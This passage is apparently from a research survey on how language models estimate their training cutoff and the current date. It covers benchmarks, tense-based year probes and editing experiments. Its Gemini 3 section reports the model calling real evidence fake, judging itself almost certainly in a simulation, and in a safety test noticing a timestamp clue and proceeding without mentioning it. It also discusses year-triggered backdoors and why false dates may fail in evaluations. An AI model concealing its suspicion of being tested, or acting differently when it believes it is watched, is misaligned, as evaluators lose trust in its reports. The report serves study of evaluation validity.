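| Grok-4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
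| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | April 2025 | February 2023, January 2025 |

GPT-OSS-120B, a model whose weights OpenAI published in August 2025, has the largest error in the table. The cutoff it gave is two years before the measured date and almost three years before the date its developer gives. Its average score fell from 0.72 on questions about events before September 2023 to 0.19 on later ones. It declined to answer only about a third of the later questions, so it was still answering questions about events long after the cutoff it gave.

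September 2021 is probably not a random mistake, because OpenAI gave the same cutoff for GPT-3.5, an early model behind ChatGPT. GPT-OSS-20B and OpenChat 3.5 also gave it as their own cutoff. In a lot of text on the web, ChatGPT states that date, and later models may have learned it from that text. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-OSS-120B to be very cautious about its knowledge, or that the model assesses itself badly, and all of these explanations could be true at once.

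*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) offers similar evidence from a subject other than dates. It tested whether models can tell which of two names they recognise better. Each model's ranking correlated at about 0.6 with how widely models in general knew the names. Among names the model demonstrably knew, the correlation with its own measured recognition was about zero. Rankings from three companies' models agreed with one another more than with the measured results. If models answer questions about their cutoffs in the same way, their answers reflect what people have written about language models and match their own training only by luck.

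Pęzik and colleagues found at least one fall in score for 34 models. Twenty of these models gave a cutoff clearly earlier than their last measured fall, and nine gave a later one. The nine included four Llama models that gave exactly the developer's cutoff date, although their scores had dropped some months before that date.

Training a model to refuse can also lower its score. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of the questions about events after December 2024, and a refusal scores badly even if the model could have answered correctly. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, GPT-4o was asked when Biden met Xi in 2023 and answered that it had no record of a meeting. When the system prompt gave its cutoff as November 2023, it correctly answered 15 November. They add that the press had already discussed a visit in October, so the model may have guessed.

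The earlier falls need more caution than the later ones. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that they may reflect separate stages of training, with Claude Sonnet 4 learning thoroughly up to early 2023 and only selectively after that. But at least eleven models, from nine companies, had their first fall on 19 or 26 February 2023. Nine companies are unlikely to have ended a stage of training within a week of each other, so a change in the difficulty of the questions, or in the web text that the companies share, seems more likely. The September 2023 fall for GPT-OSS-120B also matches, to the day, falls for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two Llama models. The model's true cutoff could therefore be some months away from that date, though this uncertainty is small compared with the two-year error in the model's own answer.

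### Claims to know and actual knowledge

A model asked for its cutoff gives one date, which it may have memorised. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, instead asked models about individual facts and recorded when they stopped claiming to know them. Their benchmark is for financial backtests, in which a model forecasts past events and must not already know the outcomes. It has 2,226 facts about the United States from 1999 to 2026, covering economic statistics, share prices and Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions.

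The model answers two multiple-choice questions about each fact. In the first, it picks the right value, for example the inflation rate in June 2023 from four close figures. The second lists every value twice, once with the claim "I know this value" and once as a guess by a model that does not know. The researchers get the actual cutoff from how accuracy changes with the date of the fact, and what they call the model-identified cutoff from how often the model claims to know the value at each date.

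A model can often do well on such questions without remembering the answers. Repeating the previous month's figure would be correct for 47% of the numerical facts, so the researchers excluded those facts when they measured knowledge. The Federal Reserve left rates unchanged in 78% of months, so the researchers weighted rises, cuts and unchanged rates equally. After these corrections, guessing scores about 27%.

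The actual cutoff is the last quarter in which accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above a threshold T:

T = C + ½(B − C)

B is the model's accuracy on facts from 2015 to 2020, and C is the 27% accuracy expected from guessing. A model with 67% accuracy on those facts would have a threshold of 47%. The model-identified cutoff is the last quarter in which the share of the time the model claims to know stays above half its level for 2015 to 2020.

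| Model | Actual cutoff | Model-identified cutoff | Answer when asked directly | Developer's date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 | October 2024 | September 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | July 2024 | none published |
| GPT-4o | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 | December 2023 | December 2023 |

The gap between the actual and model-identified cutoffs ranges from zero for GPT-5 to seven quarters for Llama 3.3. Every model with a gap kept claiming to know facts after its accuracy had dropped, which is the opposite of GPT-OSS-120B's error. The gap depends partly on the threshold. When Qian and colleagues set the threshold a third of the way up from chance instead of halfway, GPT-4o's gap grew from one quarter to six, while Llama 3.3's stayed at six or seven.

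GPT-5 estimated the end date of its knowledge well but was poor at judging which individual facts it knew. It answered 76% of the corrected set of facts correctly but marked only 38% of the full set as known. When it marked facts from before its actual cutoff as unknown, it chose the right value 75% of the time, compared with 33% for facts after the cutoff. For share prices, it was right on 59% and marked 5% as known. Some of this may be reasonable caution, because the model had only two labels to choose from. If it is three-quarters sure of an exact share price, it can fairly say "I do not know" and then give its best guess.

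The same company released GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B in the same week, but GPT-5 gave its cutoff to within a month while GPT-OSS-120B was wrong by years, so a recent model doesn't necessarily know its own cutoff. GPT-5's answer may not have come from its weights. Qian and colleagues accessed their models through an API router, the kind of service that had passed Qwen3 a date its user never wrote. Hidden text could have given GPT-5 its cutoff in the same way.

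The two benchmarks also give different cutoffs for the same models. Llama 3.3's knowledge ends in September 2023 on news questions but in the second quarter of 2021 on financial ones, and GPT-4o's ends about two quarters earlier on finance than on news. Exact financial figures appear in less text than major news does, and Llama's recall of them was weak to begin with. A model's effective cutoff therefore depends on the subject, much as Cheng and colleagues found that it varies by source.

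Even within one subject, a model's knowledge tends to taper off over several months. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this with 200 new financial questions for every month from January 2023 to September 2026. It fits a curve that is flat, falls in a straight line, then flattens at a lower score, and reports the months when the decline starts and ends. These two dates describe a model's knowledge better than one, but a model estimating today's date still has to choose a starting date.

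### Estimating the date from the cutoff

The best starting point for working out the current date is the end of the training data, even if the model knows little about the final months, because the delay before release is counted from there. Llama 3.3's stated cutoff of December 2023 is therefore a good basis for estimating the date, although it poorly describes what the model knows about finance.

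Take an illustrative model whose data end in December 2024. Its developer releases it eight months later, in August 2025, and people use it for twelve months, until August 2026. If they use it equally often throughout, the average conversation takes place halfway through that year:

expected date = end of data + delay before release + ½ × period of use

= December 2024 + 8 months + 6 months = February 2026

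The expected date is fourteen months after the cutoff. The table compares a model that calculates this date correctly with models that omit the fourteen months, get their cutoff wrong by two years, or make both errors.

| How the model estimates the date | Its estimate | Error in August 2025 | Average error | Error in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right cutoff, plus 14 months | February 2026 | 6 months | 3 months | 6 months |
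| Right cutoff, taken as today | December 2024 | 8 months | 14 months | 20 months |
| Cutoff two years too early, plus 14 months | February 2024 | 18 months | 24 months | 30 months |
| Cutoff two years too early, taken as today | December 2022 | 32 months | 38 months | 44 months |

A model that assumes today's date is its training cutoff is wrong from the day it is released, and its error grows every month. Misjudging the cutoff can make the error larger. Suppose a model's training data ends in December 2024, but the model believes it ends in December 2022. If the model takes December 2022 as today's date, the misjudged cutoff adds a full two years to its average error. If it instead adds fourteen months to account for the average time between cutoff and use, it estimates February 2024, which is still before the end of its training data. It could notice this mistake by checking whether it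 knows of anything that happened later in 2024.

GPT-OSS-120B shows that errors of this size are possible. If it mistook September 2021 for the present, it was almost four years behind on the day OpenAI released it. The bug report *When asking cursor to add the current date to documents* (2025) describes a smaller error in ordinary work. On 7 October 2025, a user asked the coding tool Cursor to insert the date, and it wrote 27 January 2025 in several files. The user did not establish why, but a model that mistakes its cutoff for today's date would make this kind of error.

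The fourteen months depend on the assumptions. According to the dates that Pęzik and colleagues list, Claude Sonnet 4 was released about four months after its developer's cutoff, and Llama 3.3 about twelve months after. Paleka and colleagues find that these delays have been getting shorter, so a model that learned the usual delay from older models would overestimate its own. Assuming a longer period of use makes the expected date later. With two years instead of one, the date in the example moves to August 2026.

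A misjudged cutoff can also mislead a model that has evidence of the date. Suppose the developer tests the same example model in March 2025, before release, using files with true timestamps. If the model places its cutoff correctly, it calculates that three months have passed since then, which is consistent with a pre-release test. If it places its cutoff in December 2022, it gets twenty-seven months and has good reason to conclude that its developer released it long ago.

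## What year a model's grammar implies and what year it states

Researchers can infer what year a language model treats as the present by asking it for the date or by looking at the tense it uses for a particular year. Writing "In 2024 there were" rather than "In 2024 there will be" treats 2024 as over. Van Adrichem and colleagues, at Stanford, measured the year a model's tenses imply and the year it states when asked, and then tried to change both. In the finished models they studied most closely, the two years nearly agree. But the models learn them at different stages of training, and a date in the prompt usually changes the stated year far more easily than the tenses.

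### The year that verb tense implies

The researchers gave each model the opening "In {year} there", with a year filled in, and recorded the probabilities of five next words. They counted "was" and "were" as past and "will" as future. They also counted "is" and "are" as future, because a sentence that begins "In 2025 there is" may continue with "an election scheduled". On average, these five words accounted for more than 90% of the probability in every model in the main comparison.

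The associative current year is the year at which the balance tips:

associative current year = the first year y for which p_y(past) < p_y(future)

Here p_y(past) is the total probability of the two past forms when the prompt contains year y, and p_y(future) is the total for the other three. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Year in the prompt | p(past) | p(future) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
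| 2022 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| 2023 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| 2024 | 0.12 | 0.83 |

The past forms lead until 2022 and lose in 2023, so this model's associative current year is 2023.

The rule holds only for plain sentences. After "In 2030, they said that in 2027 there", the right word is "were" whatever the real date, because 2027 is in the past for people speaking in 2030.

"In 2019 there" came before "were" many times in the training data, and a model can repeat that phrasing without estimating the current date. Van Adrichem and colleagues therefore tried six other openings, such as "In the magic show in {year}, there magically", and counted verbs from a long dictionary list instead of the five words. They also put the verb before the year, using pairs such as "The mood was celebratory in {year}" and "The mood is celebratory in {year}". The shift from past to present appeared each time, so it doesn't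 depend on one phrase, although it could still come from broader word statistics.

Knowledge of events gave a much poorer signal. The researchers asked two OLMo2 models, which the Allen Institute for AI publishes along with their training data, for the latest instance of 18 recurring things, such as the host of the Winter Olympics. A model that answers "PyeongChang" is answering for a year between 2018 and 2021. Before fine-tuning, the models gave the answer that was current at their cutoff only 4% of the time and a real but older answer 81% of the time. After fine-tuning, they declined 54% of the questions and gave the current answer to 25%. A model whose grammar implies that the year is 2023 may therefore still name a prime minister from several years earlier, much as Llama 2 did best on the answers for 2019.

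The same models also failed to infer tense from a named event. Given "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", which refers to 2026, they favoured the past tense, as they did for nearly everything else on a list of 29 events. Their choice of tense seems to depend on the digits of a year, and naming an event instead did not have the same effect. If that holds more widely, a document full of recent events would have little effect on a model's tenses unless it also contained years. However, these models have only one and seven billion weights, and a larger model may well infer tense from events.

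### How close the implied year comes to the cutoff

The main comparison covers 13 base models, which have been pre-trained to predict the next word but not fine-tuned. Their associative years differed from their training cutoffs by 0.85 years on average, compared with 2.71 years for the perplexity method.

Most of the tense method's advantage comes from the newer models. On the five models trained on the Pile, the perplexity method was off by an average of six months and the tense method by about five. On the other eight, the averages were about 49 months and 13.5 months. Those eight were trained largely on newer web crawls, which contain many old copies of Wikipedia articles. The gap is probably larger for them because pages from 2019 can shift the best-matching version of an article back by years, but they rarely mention 2022 and so barely affect the verb a model predicts after "In 2022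 there".

Four models matched the cutoff year exactly, seven were off by one year, and two were off by two. Eight of the nine misses were too early. This is roughly what one would expect if the models' tenses follow the training text. Much of what people write about a year appears during that year, in the present tense, and text that looks back on it has only begun to accumulate when the training data end.

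The exception is OLMo2-7B, with an associative year of 2024 against a cutoff of December 2023. That error is small, but the researchers also ran a monthly version of the test, "In {year} {month} there", and on this the same model did not favour the future tense until January 2029, 61 months late. This result accounts for over half of the total error in the monthly test and raises the average from less than five months to nine. The cause is unclear. The test dates the change only by the point where two probabilities cross, so if they stay close together for several years, a small difference could move the crossing a long way.

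### How pre-training sets the tenses

OLMo2 has two stages of pre-training, first on a large general web corpus and then on a smaller, more carefully chosen mix. Because the data are public, van Adrichem and colleagues could compare the models with simple counts from a sample of each stage's data. They counted the exact words "In {year} there" followed by each verb, and separately counted sentences that contained both a year and one of the verbs.

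| Source of the implied year | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo2-7B | 2022 | 2024 |
| Counts of the exact phrase | 2020 | 2024 |
| Counts within a sentence | 2017 | 2023 |

Both models' associative years moved forward by two years at the boundary between the stages, and both counts moved in the same direction. OLMo2-1B's associative year barely changed within each stage and did not change during the later fine-tuning. A model's tenses therefore follow its training text, and the text it is trained on last can affect them more than its volume suggests.

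This gives the sceptic some support, since counting phrases gives a year within a couple of years of the one the models imply. It may not matter much to an evaluator whether the model is estimating the present or repeating a well-learned regularity of English, because either way it writes as though it were a particular year without being told which one.

### The year a model gives when asked

The researchers measured a model's declarative current year by giving it ten prompts, taking the most probable year for each, and rounding the average. Fine-tuned models got instructions such as "As of today, what is the year?" Base models, which tend to continue a text rather than answer it, got openings such as "Today, the year is".

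Before fine-tuning, the models hardly had a declarative year to measure. At the end of pre-training, OLMo2-1B's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years, and the model gave its chosen year a probability of about 6%. OLMo2-7B's answers averaged 2016. Both models had associative years of 2023 or later by then, so their tenses were up to date, but their average answers were at least seven years too early.

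After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model trains on example instructions with good responses, both models instead answered 2023 to all ten prompts, with average probabilities of 60% and 53%. That was the training cutoff year and the most common year in the fine-tuning data. Later stages of training changed the answer very little.

Fine-tuning could have this effect because it teaches a model to answer questions, or because the examples contain the right year. Van Adrichem and colleagues separated these explanations by fine-tuning OLMo2-1B again on altered data. In one version, they deleted every example with a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the data. The resulting model answered 2021 for every prompt, while a control model trained on the full data answered 2023. Learning to follow instructions was therefore enough to produce a consistent answer. The years in the data moved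 the answer from 2021 to 2023 and raised the probability of the chosen year from 19% to 48%. The answer 2021 must come from pre-training or from undated hints in the remaining examples.

In eight other versions, they kept all the examples but added a constant to every four-digit number. With a shift of 200, 2023 became 2223, and the model trained on that version stated that the year was 2223. Seven of the eight models gave exactly the shifted year, and the eighth was off by one year. A developer can therefore largely control the year a model states through the fine-tuning data, and might change it by accident by including a batch of examples from an earlier year.

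### Where the tense comes from inside the model

The year a model's tenses imply can match the year it states even if the model computes the two separately. To look for the source of the tense, the researchers swapped a small part of OLMo2-7B's activations between two prompts.

Take "In 1960, there", which should lead to "was", and "In 2050, there", which should lead to "will". The researcher runs the model on both and records the activations at the year in one layer. She then runs the 1960 prompt again but replaces the activations' component along a single direction v with the component from the 2050 prompt:

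h_new = h_1960 + (⟨h_2050, v⟩ − ⟨h_1960, v⟩) · v

where v has length 1. With two activations and v = (1, 0), a 1960 list of (−3, 5) and a 2050 list of (4, 1) would give (4, 5). Only the part along v has changed. If that part carries the information about tense, the model should now treat 1960 as a year to come and write "will".

An algorithm searched for the best direction using about 20,000 pairs of prompts with years from 1000 to 4000, and the researchers tested the result on about 1,000 other pairs. They found such a direction in layers 4 to 22, at the last token of the year (OLMo2 splits "2002" into two tokens, "200" and "2"). A random direction gave the intended tense in only 14% of pairs, exactly the share in which both prompts called for the same tense. The search also failed in a model with random weights, so it does not succeed on every model.

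The direction is less specific to time than it sounds. In the early layers, the researchers could take the component from a sum such as "999 - 1 + 1789 is" and still set the tense correctly in more than 90% of cases, but this stopped working in later layers. The model apparently first detects a number that looks like a year, and only later distinguishes whether the text uses it as one.

A cruder intervention gave matching results. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from elsewhere in the text, and a feed-forward part, which processes each position separately. The researchers switched off one part at a time, over five neighbouring layers and at a single position, and measured how much the tense shifted. The largest effects came from early layers at the year and late layers at the last word. Models recall ordinary facts in a similar way, and here the year corresponds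 to the subject and the tense to a fact about it.

Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026), in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, studied how the year in a prompt affects which fact a model recalls. They gave four open models with seven or eight billion parameters prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where the correct club depends on the year. The year affected the answer in two ways. In the early and middle layers, it changed the model's representation of Ronaldo. From the middle layers onwards, information about the year also passed directly to the last word of the prompt. When they moved the representation of the subject from a prompt with one year into a prompt with another, the first year's answer became more likely and the second year's became less likely, while answers for other years hardly changed.

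They kept only questions that the models answered correctly, so their results don't show how often a year has this effect, only that a model can make good use of a year inside the sentence it is completing. The model also makes good use of the year in the tense test, where it is again inside the sentence. To use a statement elsewhere in the prompt that the current year is 2040, the model also has to compare the year in the sentence with a present that differs from the one it learned.

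### No consistent source for the stated year

Asking the model directly gave a much messier result. Van Adrichem and colleagues asked for today's date and for the current year, each once as a question and once as a label for the model to complete. Each of these four wordings came with ten sets of worked examples before it. They switched off parts of OLMo2-7B as before and measured the effect on the first three digits of the answer.

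The positions and layers that mattered tended to be the same within one wording but changed between wordings. The first piece of the prompt was often the most influential, even when it had nothing to do with time, probably because models give it a lot of attention by default. The researchers conclude that models have no consistent pathway for stating the year and do not use the one for tense.

The evidence supports the second half of that conclusion better than the first. The positions clearly differ, but the search for a single direction, which worked well for tense, was run only in the tense experiment.

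The choice of model may also matter. The paper calls the traced model just OLMo2-7B, which is also its name for the version before fine-tuning. If the traced model was that version, it had no settled declarative year yet, and we would expect a scattered result.

### Attempts to change the year

The simplest way to change the year is to state another one. The researchers put "The current year is {target year}" in the system prompt, for each year from 1900 to 2250, and tested two versions of OLMo2-1B. One had ordinary fine-tuning, and the other was fine-tuned with "The current year is 2023" in its system prompt throughout.

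The version with the dated prompts gave exactly the target year in 94.6% of cases, compared with 50.7% for the ordinary version. It had seen only 2023 in the date line, but it learned to read whatever year appeared there. The associative year matched the target in 1.7% of cases for this version and 1.4% for the other. Even these matches were partly due to chance. The associative year always fell between 2019 and 2030, so it could match only 12 of the 351 targets.

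An exact match is a harsh test, since a model could move most of the way and score nothing. The researchers therefore also scored the tenses across all the years:

score = −(1/N) · Σ log p_y(correct tense)

N is the number of years, and the correct tense is past for years before the target and future from the target onwards. A perfect model scores 0, and one that always gives both tenses equal probability scores 0.69. On all eight targets the paper lists scores for, the version with the dated prompts did worse than the ordinary one, for example 0.96 against 0.64 when the target was 1988. Training it to use the date line had improved its answers about the year but not its choice of tense.

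The results are less clear for other model families. Google makes Gemma and Alibaba makes Qwen, and the number in each name is the model's size in billions of weights.

| Model | Stated year matches the target | Associative year matches the target |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 100% | 15.7% |
| Gemma3-1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma3-4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma3-12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma3-27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
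| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 100% | 53.3% |

Prompting did not reliably move the associative year in any model, and Van Adrichem and colleagues take the results as confirmation that it fails to do so. But 53.3% is 187 of the 351 target years, so the associative year did move in many cases. In Gemma3-4B and Qwen3.5-2B, the tenses matched the target more often than the answers did, slightly in one model and clearly in the other. Size doesn't explain the pattern, since the associative year barely moved in Qwen3.5-9B but moved in over a third of cases in the much smaller Qwen3.5-2B. The 1.7% result applies to only one small model, but in the others too, the stated year is a poor guide to whether the tenses have moved.

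To explain the resistance, the researchers cite *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026), which examines how models come to arrange months in a circle and years along a smooth curve. The arrangement follows from how often words occur together, and for two months this depends mainly on the time between them. The arrangement survived even when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because so many other words vary with the season. A year's links to its tenses may have similarly broad support, but the parallel is loose because removing sentences from training data is quite different from adding one to a prompt.

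Retraining did somewhat better than prompting. The table below shows six of the eight targets tried on OLMo2-1B. Each cell gives the stated year first and the associative year second. The prompting column gives results for the version of the model that had seen dated prompts.

| Target | Year in the prompt | Fine-tuning on shifted years | Edit to the stated year | Edit to the tenses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
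| 1988 | 1988 / 2022 | 1988 / 2020 | 1988 / 2023 | 2023 / 1988 |
| 2008 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2020 | 2008 / 2022 | 2023 / 2005 |
| 2029 | 2029 / 2029 | 2030 / 2029 | 2029 / 2022 | 2023 / 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 / 2024 | 2041 / 2040 | 2041 / 2020 | 2023 / 2041 |
| 2058 | 2058 / 2030 | 2058 / 2050 | 2058 / 2022 | 2023 / 2060 |
| 2223 | 2223 / 2023 | 2223 / 2022 | 2223 / 2020 | 2022 / 2223 |

Fine-tuning on shifted years moved the year implied by the model's tenses forward by a few decades, but never back before 2020. A plausible reason is that pre-training includes a vast amount of text that treats 2010 as past but very little about 2035, so examples set in later years contradict less of what the model has learned. When the fine-tuning year was 2223, the effect disappeared and the associative year fell back to 2022.

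Weight editing changes a small, chosen part of a model's weights to give it a particular association. The researchers edited the stated year with a method that rewrites one fact, and the tenses with one that rewrites many associations at once. They trained the tense edit on openings such as "In {year} he" and "During {year} they", then tested it on "In {year} there" to see whether it worked on new wording. The year implied by the tenses came within six years of every target and matched five of the eight exactly, but the model still gave 2022 or 2023 when asked for the year. The edit to the stated year didn't carry over to the tenses, which still implied a year between 2020 and 2023. The obvious next experiment is to apply both edits to the same model.

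Another method changes the model's activations as it runs and leaves its weights unchanged. *Time Travel Engine* (An, Liu et al., 2026) computed the average difference between activations for an older era and for the modern one, then added it to the model's activations as it wrote. Steering towards Early Modern English made the model use "thou" and "hath" and express some of the period's outlook. However, the paper's modern era starts in 1700, so the method as tested could not move a model from 2023 to 2026.

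### What a false date leaves unchanged

None of these experiments tested a model's conduct, so the likely consequence for evaluators is an inference. Suppose an evaluator writes "The current year is 2030" in the system prompt. The model could answer "2030" when asked the year and still write "In 2028 there will be", as if 2028 were still to come, so its answer wouldn't show that it had fully accepted the date. A test that changes only the date in the prompt could therefore change the year the model states but leave the year its grammar implies near the end of its training data.

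How much this matters depends on which of the two years affects a model's behaviour. The year-trigger experiments paired bad behaviour with a year in the prompt, and a model can respond to that without changing the tenses it uses. A model that reasons in writing about whether its developer has released it would probably use the year it can state. But a tendency from pre-training might follow the associative year without the model ever mentioning a date. Nobody has yet trained a backdoor that depends on the associative year.

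An evaluator can check whether a false date changes the model's tenses. She can run "In {year} there" under that date and use the model's probabilities to find the year where the tense changes from past to future. If she can see only the model's output, she can collect many completions and count the verbs in each tense. If the change still happens near the training cutoff, she knows the false date has not affected everything the model writes.

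### Signs of a reference point in larger models

Most of the Stanford work used models with one or seven billion weights, and none had more than 27 billion. Evidence from larger models is thinner and answers slightly different questions. Li, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Other Mind*, asked 12 models, including GPT-4o, to rate how similar two years are, for every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. They compared the ratings with several formulas, one of which measures distance from a reference year R. For two years on the same side of R, it is

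d(i, j) = | log|R − i| − log|R − j| |

With R set to 2025, the distance between 2005 and 2015 is 0.69, while the distance between 1815 and 1825 is only 0.05. A ten-year gap counts for much less when it is far from the present, and people judge time in a similar way. This formula was the best fit for six of the 12 models, including GPT-4o and the largest Llama and Qwen models.

The result is weaker evidence for a sense of the present than it first appears, because Li and colleagues chose 2025 as the reference year. When they looked for the years each model distinguished most sharply, without fixing a reference year, they got 2024 for GPT-4o but 2010 for Llama 3.1 70B and 2011 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. *Structured yet Bounded Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that four models judged events relative to a "now", and that they did so consistently for events within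 about 50 years of it.

Large models do not always interpret a question relative to the current date. *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that GPT-4.1 answered yes to the title question when asked for a single word. It also answered that mammoths were still alive in December. The post reports the same behaviour in GPT-4o, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, Claude and Gemini. These were informal tests with odd questions, and the models may simply have read "December" as any December, but that reading still ignores the current date, which a person would use to assume the most recent December.

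The Stanford experiments mostly worked in whole years, which also limits their use for studying tests before release. Claude Opus 5 was released about two months after its training data ended. A model with exactly the right associative year could therefore be unable to infer from that year whether it has been released. The monthly version of the tense test is closer to what evaluators would need, but its five-year error on OLMo2-7B makes it hard to rely on for a single model.

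## Gemini 3 and the true date it took for a test

In the Stanford experiments, a date line in the prompt often changed the year a model stated. But Google's Gemini 3 sometimes rejected the true date it was given, calling it a trick or part of a test. Google released the model and added it to its search engine on 18 November 2025 (Goldman, 2025, *Google releases its heavily hyped Gemini 3 AI in a sweeping rollout*).

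### Karpathy's argument with the model

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later ran AI at Tesla, had access to Gemini 3 a day early. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces his account in the review *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*. Karpathy told the model that the year was 2025. Its replies rejected the date and kept giving made-up reasons why he must be tricking it or playing an elaborate joke.

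He then gave it articles and images from 2025. The model called them all fake and accused him of making them with generative AI. It argued that real Wikipedia entries were generated too. When he supplied Google Image Search results, it cited tiny details in the thumbnails as signs of forgery.

Karpathy eventually realised that he had left the model's search tool off. Once he turned it on, the model searched the web and conceded that he was right. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* reports that he had been trying to prove the date was 17 November 2025, while the model insisted that it was still 2024. His evidence, it says, included news of Warren Buffett's investment in Alphabet and of a delay to the game Grand Theft Auto VI. After checking both, the model wrote "My internal clock was wrong" and apologised for gaslighting him.

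Karpathy thought he might have had an earlier version of the model with an outdated system prompt. If that prompt gave a date in 2024, the model had some reason to rely on the developer's text over a user's claim. His experience alone is therefore weak evidence about the model that Google released the next day.

### Doubts under a correct date

Other users saw similar behaviour after the release. Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about recent events in AI, asked Gemini 3 to edit her work. In the lightly summarised reasoning that Google shows users, Gemini treated her nonfiction as fiction set in an imagined 2025. The system prompt gave the true date, 18 November 2025, but the model put the real date in 2023 or 2024. The reasoning also expressed doubt that GPT-5 existed, though OpenAI had released it three months earlier.

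The edits Blair got back contained no hint of this, so someone who read only the answer would have assumed that the model accepted the date.

Mowshowitz also relays Blair's observation that Gemini often put the chance that it was in a simulated environment above 99%. Blair reported that it sometimes ran searches to check, and that these often made it more confident that it was. During a casual coding task that needed no search, it put the chance that it was in an evaluation between 10% and 65%. Another user, Williawa, found that Gemini doubted the date in a substantial fraction of their sessions with the coding tool Cursor, and that it also doubted web search results.

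The behaviour continued into February 2026, when a user who switches between several models at work published extracts from Gemini 3's reasoning on simple questions. When asked who led the US Department of War, the model answered correctly, but only after considering whether news from 2026 was satire or came from an alternate reality. When asked which language models were at the frontier, it classed GPT-5.2 and Grok 4 as speculative. On a question about the vice president, it decided that its search results were "almost certainly simulated". Its prompt gave the current date as 12 February 2026, which the model took as further evidence that someone was testing it.

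The same user asked for the most surprising events of 2026 so far. Gemini considered whether the clock was set wrong, whether the user wanted predictions, and whether it was in a testing mode, then decided to write a forecast as if it were current news. The user found that Gemini nearly always reached a reasonable answer, but only after a lot of wasted processing.

Search convinced Gemini 3 of the date in its argument with Karpathy, but in these later cases neither search nor a correct date in the prompt did.

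These are individual observations, so they can't be used to estimate how often the behavior occurs. People publish strange conversations but rarely ordinary ones, and Williawa's "substantial fraction" is an impression not based on a count. Zahran and colleagues did count replies that questioned the date, but in other model families. The reports establish that Gemini 3 could reason this way on everyday questions, and that several people observed it independently.

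### What Google has published

The known limitations listed in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) include hallucinations and occasional slowness, but not confusion about dates. The card gives the model's knowledge cutoff as January 2025.

Google DeepMind's safety testers noticed that the model sometimes recognised when it was in an artificial setting. The company's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) quotes the model's reasoning from a test in which it had to act without raising suspicion. The prompt gave the time as 6:00 on 22 November 2024. When the model sent an email and looked it up, the timestamp was 8:00. Its reasoning suggested this might be a "simulation artifact", and it carried on without mentioning the discrepancy.

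The model's suspicion was correct in that test, but it missed a much larger clue, at least in the passage quoted. A model with training data up to January 2025 cannot be running in November 2024, so the stated date alone proved that the setting was false. The model mentioned a two-hour error but not the wrong year, presumably because it also assumed the year was 2024. With Blair and the user in February, Gemini took a true date as a sign of a test, but here it did not object to a false one. This is a single transcript, but it suggests that Gemini was checking dates against the wrong year.

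Google DeepMind also looked through the model's output from training. The company found at least one case in which the model suspected it was being tested, and others in which it reacted emotionally to situations that seemed contradictory or impossible. In one of the latter, it wrote "My trust in reality is fading". The company doesn't report how often either happened and describes the work as early.

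Google comes closest to acknowledging the date problem in its advice to developers. *Prompting strategies* recommends extra system instructions for Gemini 3 Flash, another model in the family. One tells the model to follow the supplied date when it writes search queries and to "Remember it is 2026 this year". Another gives its cutoff as January 2025. The reminder about the year suggests that the model does not reliably use the date it already has.

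According to Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide*, the company shut down the preview version of Gemini 3 Pro on 9 March 2026 and directed developers to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The user reports from November and February are therefore a poor guide to the Gemini models people use now.

### Headlines as evidence of the date

A headline from after the training cutoff is imperfect evidence of the date, because anyone can make one up. How much it should change a model's estimate of the date depends on the probability the model already assigned to a later date and how much more likely the headline is if the date really is later.

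Let L be the claim that the date is past the model's cutoff year, and h the headlines it sees. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

P(L | h) / P(not L | h) = [P(L) / P(not L)] × [P(h | L) / P(h | not L)]

The left side is the odds of a later date after reading the headlines. The first bracket on the right is those odds before reading them, and the second is the likelihood ratio, which measures the strength of the evidence.

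Suppose a model initially assigns a 5% probability to the date being past its cutoff year, which is odds of 1 to 19. It is ten times more likely to see the headlines if they are real than if someone fabricated them. The headlines therefore raise the odds to 10 to 19, a probability of 10/29, or 34%, so a trick is still more likely. If the model starts at 95% instead, or odds of 19 to 1, the same headlines raise the odds to 190 to 1, which is above 99%.

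Both models gave the headlines the same weight, so one ends up wrong only because of its starting belief. Gemini 3's starting belief was badly wrong. Its training data ran to January 2025, so no conversation with the finished model could take place in 2024, and the public first used it ten months after the cutoff. If it had reasoned correctly from its reported cutoff, it would have started close to 100% confident that 2024 was over. However, models often place their cutoffs too early, and Gemini 3 may have done the same.

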